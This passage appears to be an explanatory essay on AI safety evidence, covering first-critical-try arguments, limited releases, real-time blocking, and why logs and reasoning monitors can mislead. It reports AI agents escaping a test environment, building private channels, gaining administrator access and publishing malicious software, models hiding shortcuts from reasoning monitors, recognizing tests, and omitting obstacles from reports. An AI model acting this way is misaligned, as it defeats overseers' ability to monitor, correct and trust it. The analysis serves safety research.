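Wentworth lists several ways the process could fail, including a sudden jump in ability, an AI that deceives its developers, and training that hides problems instead of removing them. He also thinks people may not know what to look for. In his example, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works, so a log would record a satisfied user and excellent engineering. Nobody thought to ask whether it could easily become a bomb, and by the time somebody works that out, the plans have spread widely online.

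His historical example is leaded gasoline, which made engines run more smoothly but slowly poisoned people. A short laboratory test could not have revealed the damage, which became clear only after decades of large-scale use. Governments eventually phased out leaded gasoline for cars, but that correction came too late for the people already harmed.

Trial and error also needs a result that people can measure. In an example Wentworth quotes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, a campaigner can experiment to find out what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but can't learn the same way whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants.

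*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth, considers whether developers could start with an AI that mostly accepts correction and carefully work toward one that always does. It still says that trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail.

### Carlsmith and the first critical try

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) examines the idea that humanity will have only one chance to get powerful AI right. The standard argument is that developers will at some point build an AI that could kill or disempower all humans if it tried, and that survival will from then on depend on the AI not choosing to do so. The first such moment is the "first critical try," and people may not know when it has arrived.

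Carlsmith doesn't take the first premise for granted, and he thinks people should try to make it false. He separates four situations in which AIs could disempower humanity:

| What the AIs could do | How hard Carlsmith thinks it is to avoid |
|---|---|
| One AI could take over alone | Avoidable if the rest of the world stays strong enough to stop it |
| A group could take over by coordinating | Harder, because people may need some AIs to restrain others |
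| Many could seek power separately over a short period and together leave humans powerless | Harder still, because cutting off communication between the AIs would not be enough |
| Many could do the same over a long period | Easier than over a short period, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

The speed of monitoring and correction matters most in the last situation. A developer that contains an escaped AI within weeks has regained control before another escapes six months later, but it may not have time if both escape in the same week.

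For the second situation, Carlsmith suggests that AIs might be unable to coordinate without private channels. The Hugging Face attack weakens that hope, because OpenAI's agents created their own channels. After OpenAI removed one in early July, the agents had another within days.

Having only one chance is not necessarily alarming. Carlsmith points out that anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water is betting their life that it isn't poisoned, and that this is a good bet. Engineers also landed people on the moon on the first attempt, after learning from safer work that was similar enough. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether work with weaker AIs is similar enough to prepare developers for dangerous ones.

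Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, accepts in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) that people can learn from earlier systems, but argues that any test they can survive differs from the real case because it is safe. Lending somebody ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion, because they can tell when stealing is worthwhile.

His example of the Viking 1 Mars lander shows how a remote patch can prevent later ones. In November 1982, engineers sent the lander a software update to help its aging battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could never receive another. A hosted model is much easier to reach, but its developer also needs working systems to correct it. On July 19, OpenAI's agents had administrator access to some of the company's research machines. OpenAI regained control,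 and its customer services were unaffected. An AI that took over the systems used to monitor and stop it would be much harder to correct.

Yudkowsky's analogies show that useful preparation can still be inadequate, but they don't establish how much developers can learn from weaker AIs. OpenAI's closed environment is a small piece of evidence for his view, because more capable agents got out even though the company had tested it.

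### Small failures as warnings

Carlsmith notes that people can learn from failures that fall short of extinction, for example by catching an AI trying to seize power. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher quoted in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, thinks AIs may try to deceive people before they can do it well, which would give developers some chances to respond.

The Hugging Face attack partly supports this reply. It led Anthropic to search its own test records, and OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. But the attack followed smaller failures in May, June and early July. OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses those failures exposed, then restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing.

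Cotra doubts that the next warning will be as clear. These agents made little effort to hide from human investigators, and she thinks they easily could have. She writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident "feels like" more than half the way to a full AI takeover, though this is only an impression. She also expected that within about six months, by around February 2027, AIs would be able to run a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company.

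Luck also affects whether developers see recoverable failures before an irreversible one. If each serious failure independently has a 1 in 20 chance of being irreversible, the chance that the first ten are all recoverable is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. That leaves about a 40% chance of at least one irreversible failure among the first ten, unless developers learn enough from the early ones to change the odds.

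### Releasing a model to fewer people

A limited release reduces any harm that grows with the number of users. If a model gives bad medical advice, far fewer people will receive it in a trial with 1,000 users than in a worldwide launch. The developer can also choose users who are unlikely to misuse the model.

A limited trial gives less protection when a single use can cause a disaster. If this happens once in a million uses, and 1,000 people each use the model ten times a day for 30 days, the trial's 300,000 uses carry a 26% chance of at least one disaster. A disaster is less likely during the trial than during a wide release, but it would be no smaller.

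A trial that goes well can also be falsely reassuring. By the rule of three, 300,000 uses without a disaster exclude only rates above about one in 100,000, which is ten times the true rate in this example. If the developer then released the model for ten million uses a day, it should expect ten disasters on the first day.

The main model behind the Hugging Face attack had no outside users. OpenAI's long-running model, which only some of its staff could use, still published code that others copied. For agents, limits on what the model can reach may therefore matter more than limits on who can use it. If PocketOS had kept a backup that its coding agent could not delete, the company could have restored its data.

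### Blocking harm before it happens

Real-time blocking avoids the delay by checking an answer before the user sees it, or an action before it runs. For example, if an agent tries to delete a database, the software can hold the command until a person approves it. The person can take an hour to decide because the database stays intact in the meantime, whereas an alert sent after the deletion would come too late to prevent it.

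Agents can do a lot while people respond to an alert. Hugging Face's record of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. If these were spread evenly over a 48-hour weekend, about 180 would occur while a developer took the full 30 minutes OpenAI now allows.

OpenAI found after the attack that its automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. It uses this reviewer on released products but had left it off during the tests. ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could also make models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test. These findings are good evidence for leaving such protections on whenever a test allows it. But if a hundredfold reduction applied to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, seven would still have attacked, and any of them could have shared its discoveries with the rest.

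A live monitor like Anthropic's, which ends the run when a model tries to escape, doesn't interfere with a test of hacking ability, whereas a classifier that refuses every hacking request would make the test useless.

Blocking also stops legitimate work. When Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company had to switch to an open-weight model during an emergency. Giving verified security teams special access would reduce this problem, provided they have it before an incident.

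A block works only if its designers can describe the danger. A rule against deleting backups is easy to write, but a classifier would probably allow the request for Wentworth's fusion generator, because it seemed harmless to everyone.

### One dangerous answer among billions

Biological misuse combines several of these problems. In a hypothetical case, a hosted model answers three billion messages a day, and one answer helps someone overcome an obstacle to making a dangerous pathogen. The developer's classifier misses the answer, and nobody reads the exchange. Four months later, the person releases the pathogen.

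Once officials suspect a deliberate release, the developer searches its log and finds the conversation. It bans the account the same day and corrects the classifier the next, but neither step stops the pathogen from spreading. If new infections double every five days, there will be 64 times as many a month later, whether or not the model is still running. In the total-harm formula, the resulting deaths count toward the loss that no correction can undo.

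A developer should therefore tolerate many more false alarms for this danger than for most others. If its classifier wrongly blocks one harmless message in 100,000, it will refuse 30,000 harmless requests a day. Those refusals would hinder people, especially biologists, but an epidemic would do far more harm. Even a strict classifier can miss something, so for the most dangerous subjects the developer may also need to keep the knowledge out of the model or restrict access to vetted researchers.

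The log is still useful after the release:

- Police can use the account details to look for the attacker and try to prevent a second attack.
- Health officials can learn what the attacker was trying to make, which may help them choose tests and treatments.
- The developer can find other people who received similar help and may not have acted on it yet.

The log identifies only an account, so if the attacker used a stolen one, it could lead police to the wrong person. Under a 30-day retention limit, the conversation will have been deleted three months before the outbreak begins.

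The log is most valuable during the four months between the answer and the release. The user already has the dangerous information, but nobody has been infected. If the developer improves its classifier during that time and reruns it over stored conversations, it may find the conversation it missed while the police can still stop the attack.

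## When a model's recorded behaviour is poor evidence

Searching old conversations for a missed danger works only if the log shows what the model was really doing. The equivalent assumption is safe for drugs. Patients may mention more side effects when a researcher phones them, but cetirizine acts on the body the same way whether or not anyone is recording side effects. An AI model may act differently, or explain itself differently, when something in its input suggests a test. When a developer trains a model to stop a fault, the training may hide the fault instead of removing it.

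Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer comparison than any medicine. In 2015 US regulators announced that software in the cars detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had uncovered the problem by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, but training can produce similar behaviour in a language model without anyone intending it.

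### Google's falling count of shortcuts

Many models write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read this text, or have another model read it, for signs of cheating or sabotage, but it can be incomplete. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers gave models hints to the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its chain of thought mentioned the hint only 25% of the time.

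Training can make the text less complete still. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to score well in training without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

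| What Google measured | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Shortcut-related terms in the model's reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions that go with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer with only the first figure would have thought the penalty was working very well. But suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts early in the run and 26% more, or 1,260, late in the run. The number it mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801, while the number it took silently would have risen from 112 to about 459.

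In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer available for scoring, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. The size of the effect is less certain because the run was small and not part of any production model, and the 26% figure is based on signs of shortcuts rather than confirmed ones.

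Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Other companies have struggled to follow the same rule. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to this kind of pressure in about 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the second such accident at the company. One mistake in a training setup is enough to cause this, even if nobody intends any concealment.

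### Why training can favor hidden faults

The problem remains even if developers don't penalize the written reasoning, because they still penalize bad actions and can penalize only the ones they catch. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyzes an agent that earns reward for completing a task and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule.

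An invented example shows how the incentives work. Completing a task earns 10 points, and a caught violation costs 20. An agent that follows the rules completes 40% of its tasks, while one that breaks them completes 90%. Following the rules therefore earns 4 points on average. Breaking them earns 9 points minus the expected penalty, so it pays whenever

**chance of detection < extra reward from breaking the rule ÷ penalty**

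Here the break-even detection rate is 5 ÷ 20, or 25%. If the monitor catches 30% of violations, breaking the rules earns only 3 points on average, and training should favor obedience. But if the agent finds a kind of violation that the monitor catches only 5% of the time, it earns 8 points, twice as much as obedience. Training then removes the violations that the monitor usually catches and reinforces those it usually misses. The count of detected violations falls, as Google's count of shortcut-related terms did.

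A better monitor raises the chance of detection, but Baum argues that this becomes a cat-and-mouse game, because further training can also help the agent evade the new monitor. Separate training in good conduct may not be enough either. If an agent can tell that training apart from ordinary tasks, it can learn to follow safety rules only when a task seems designed to teach them.

This analysis shows what the reward favors, which may differ from what a particular model has learned, and Anthropic's evidence is mixed. After the intrusions by its models, Anthropic looked for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on. It found examples in its training runs, but they did not become more common during training. Adding more alignment exercises reduced the bias in a test kept out of training. That counts against the most pessimistic reading of Baum, though a model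 that had learned to behave well in anything resembling an alignment exercise might also improve on that test.

### The monitor that Mythos 5's reasoning misled

In the most serious intrusion during Anthropic's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software. When Anthropic later tested its new monitors on the recorded behaviour, the monitor that reads written reasoning missed this case. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to judge that no real harm was occurring.

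The mistake is understandable. Mythos 5's prompt did say that it was in a simulation without internet access, and a person who read only its reasoning might have reached the same verdict. The evidence against the simulation was in what the model had seen and done:

- Anthropic showed the results of Mythos 5's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. Without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognize a real system.
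- In several places Mythos 5 had responded to signs of the real internet by noting that its next step would work either way.
- When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, it was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

The third finding is the clearest case of behavior that depends on the audience. It also shows that interviewing a model is a weak substitute for monitoring it, because the answers varied with how the investigators asked.

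None of this proves that Mythos 5 knew the truth and lied. A model whose reasoning is biased towards finishing the task could produce the same record, which is closer to Anthropic's explanation. The difference hardly matters for monitoring, because sincere but biased reasoning misled the monitor as well as a deliberate lie would have. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail in this situation, where a model's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

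### Models that recognize tests

Sometimes a model's reasoning openly mentions being watched. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, published an extract in which a model was told not to use code for intermediate calculations. The model first reasoned that there was no penalty because "they can't know". It then realized that its use of code would be visible and decided it had "better abide" by the rule. Someone who read only a log of its actions would see a model following instructions. The written reasoning was the useful part of this record, although it was misleading in the case of Mythos 5.

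Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), whose main findings Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests, but Mowshowitz thinks equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

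Evaluation awareness makes good results hard to interpret. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may respect limits much better, or it may be better at recognizing this kind of test, or both.

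Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length. Suppose a model behaves well in all 100 tests but recognizes 41 of them as tests. Only the other 59 are informative about how it acts when it doesn't suspect a test, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5% for its rate of misbehavior there, instead of the 3% it would give if all 100 were informative. That loss is modest, but researchers can count only the awareness that a model reveals. If it silently recognized all 100, the results would set no limit on that rate.

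OpenAI says its findings about GPT-6 Astra evading monitors came largely from tests in which researchers told the model to try. A model that can evade monitoring when asked may not tend to do so unprompted. OpenAI's other tests found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions, but evaluation awareness could have affected those tests too.

### What real use, actions and internal activity add

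Monitoring after release should help when a model behaves better because it suspects a test, as measurements on the road did with Volkswagen's cars. Real use is harder to mistake for a test, since a customer's conversation may come with years of untidy files and a half-finished project, which would take a lot of work to fake. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, wrongly suspecting one during real use would only improve its behaviour.

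A model can also behave worse because it believes it is being tested. In the Claude intrusions, the models did more damage because they treated real companies' systems as part of an exercise. A model that suspects a test may be more careful if the test seems to be about its conduct, but less careful if it seems to be about hacking, since nobody gets hurt in a simulation. Anthropic considers this unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out an attack. That is reasonable for most customers, but companies that hire security testers do ask for attacks on practice systems, and a wrong setting could again connect such a system to the internet.

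The second reply is that a hosted model's log can contain actions as well as words. If an agent deletes a database, the command is in the log whatever the agent wrote about it. Anthropic's live monitors, which block dangerous actions, reliably caught the behavior that its reasoning monitor missed. Mowshowitz expects reasoning monitors to lose most of their value in the cases that matter most, but he accepts that for now a monitor that sees both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

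Actions are poor evidence when the same action can be either honest or harmful. Programmers publish software packages every day, so a monitor can't identify a harmful one without information about what is in the package and why someone is publishing it. Omissions are even harder to catch, because a sentence missing from a report doesn't trigger a rule against dangerous commands. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, was more likely than its predecessor to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

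A third source of evidence is the model's internal activity. Before answering a message, a model turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers use interpretability tools to try to work out what these numbers represent. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one such tool. An autoencoder compresses data into a shorter form from which it can rebuild the original. Here the data are activations, and the shorter form is ordinary text that a person or another model can read.

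Interpretability tools might reveal that a model suspects a test even when its written reasoning doesn't mention one. Anthropic tried interpretability methods on the Mythos 5 record and found weak signs that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. Evidence this weak could not have settled on its own whether Mythos 5 believed what it wrote.

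### What a long clean record supports

Even a genuine example of restraint can be partly luck. In another of the intrusions, an internal Anthropic model stopped its attack as soon as it realized the target was real. When Anthropic restarted the model from various points in that record, it kept attacking in most of the runs. Someone who read only the original log would have greatly overestimated the model's caution.

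A hosted model can repeat a kind of task often enough to show that serious violations are rare. Suppose an agent completes ten million tasks without a serious violation, and the developer's monitors would have caught any that occurred. By the rule of three, the violation rate for tasks like those is probably below 1 in 3.3 million, which is far lower than any drug trial can establish. But suppose the agent had the power to delete a customer's backups in only 1,000 of those tasks. For tasks where it has that power, the record excludes only deletion rates above about 1 in 330. If the developer then gives the agent the same power in 100,000 tasks a day, the record is compatible with as many as 300 deletions a day.

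Higher stakes can also change the incentives. In the invented example, a monitor that caught 30% of violations was enough to make obeying the rules score higher than breaking them, by 4 points to 3. If the agent meets a task that it can't complete within the rules, obeying them scores nothing, and breaking them still scores 3. The same agent, with the same monitor, could therefore obey the rules on every ordinary task and break them on the first task that it can't complete within them.

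OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to add that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A clean record is strong evidence that a model will keep behaving well in the conditions where people have watched it, but weaker evidence when the model has new permissions, a harder task or more to gain from breaking a rule. A developer who widens an agent's access should therefore restart the clean record from that day.
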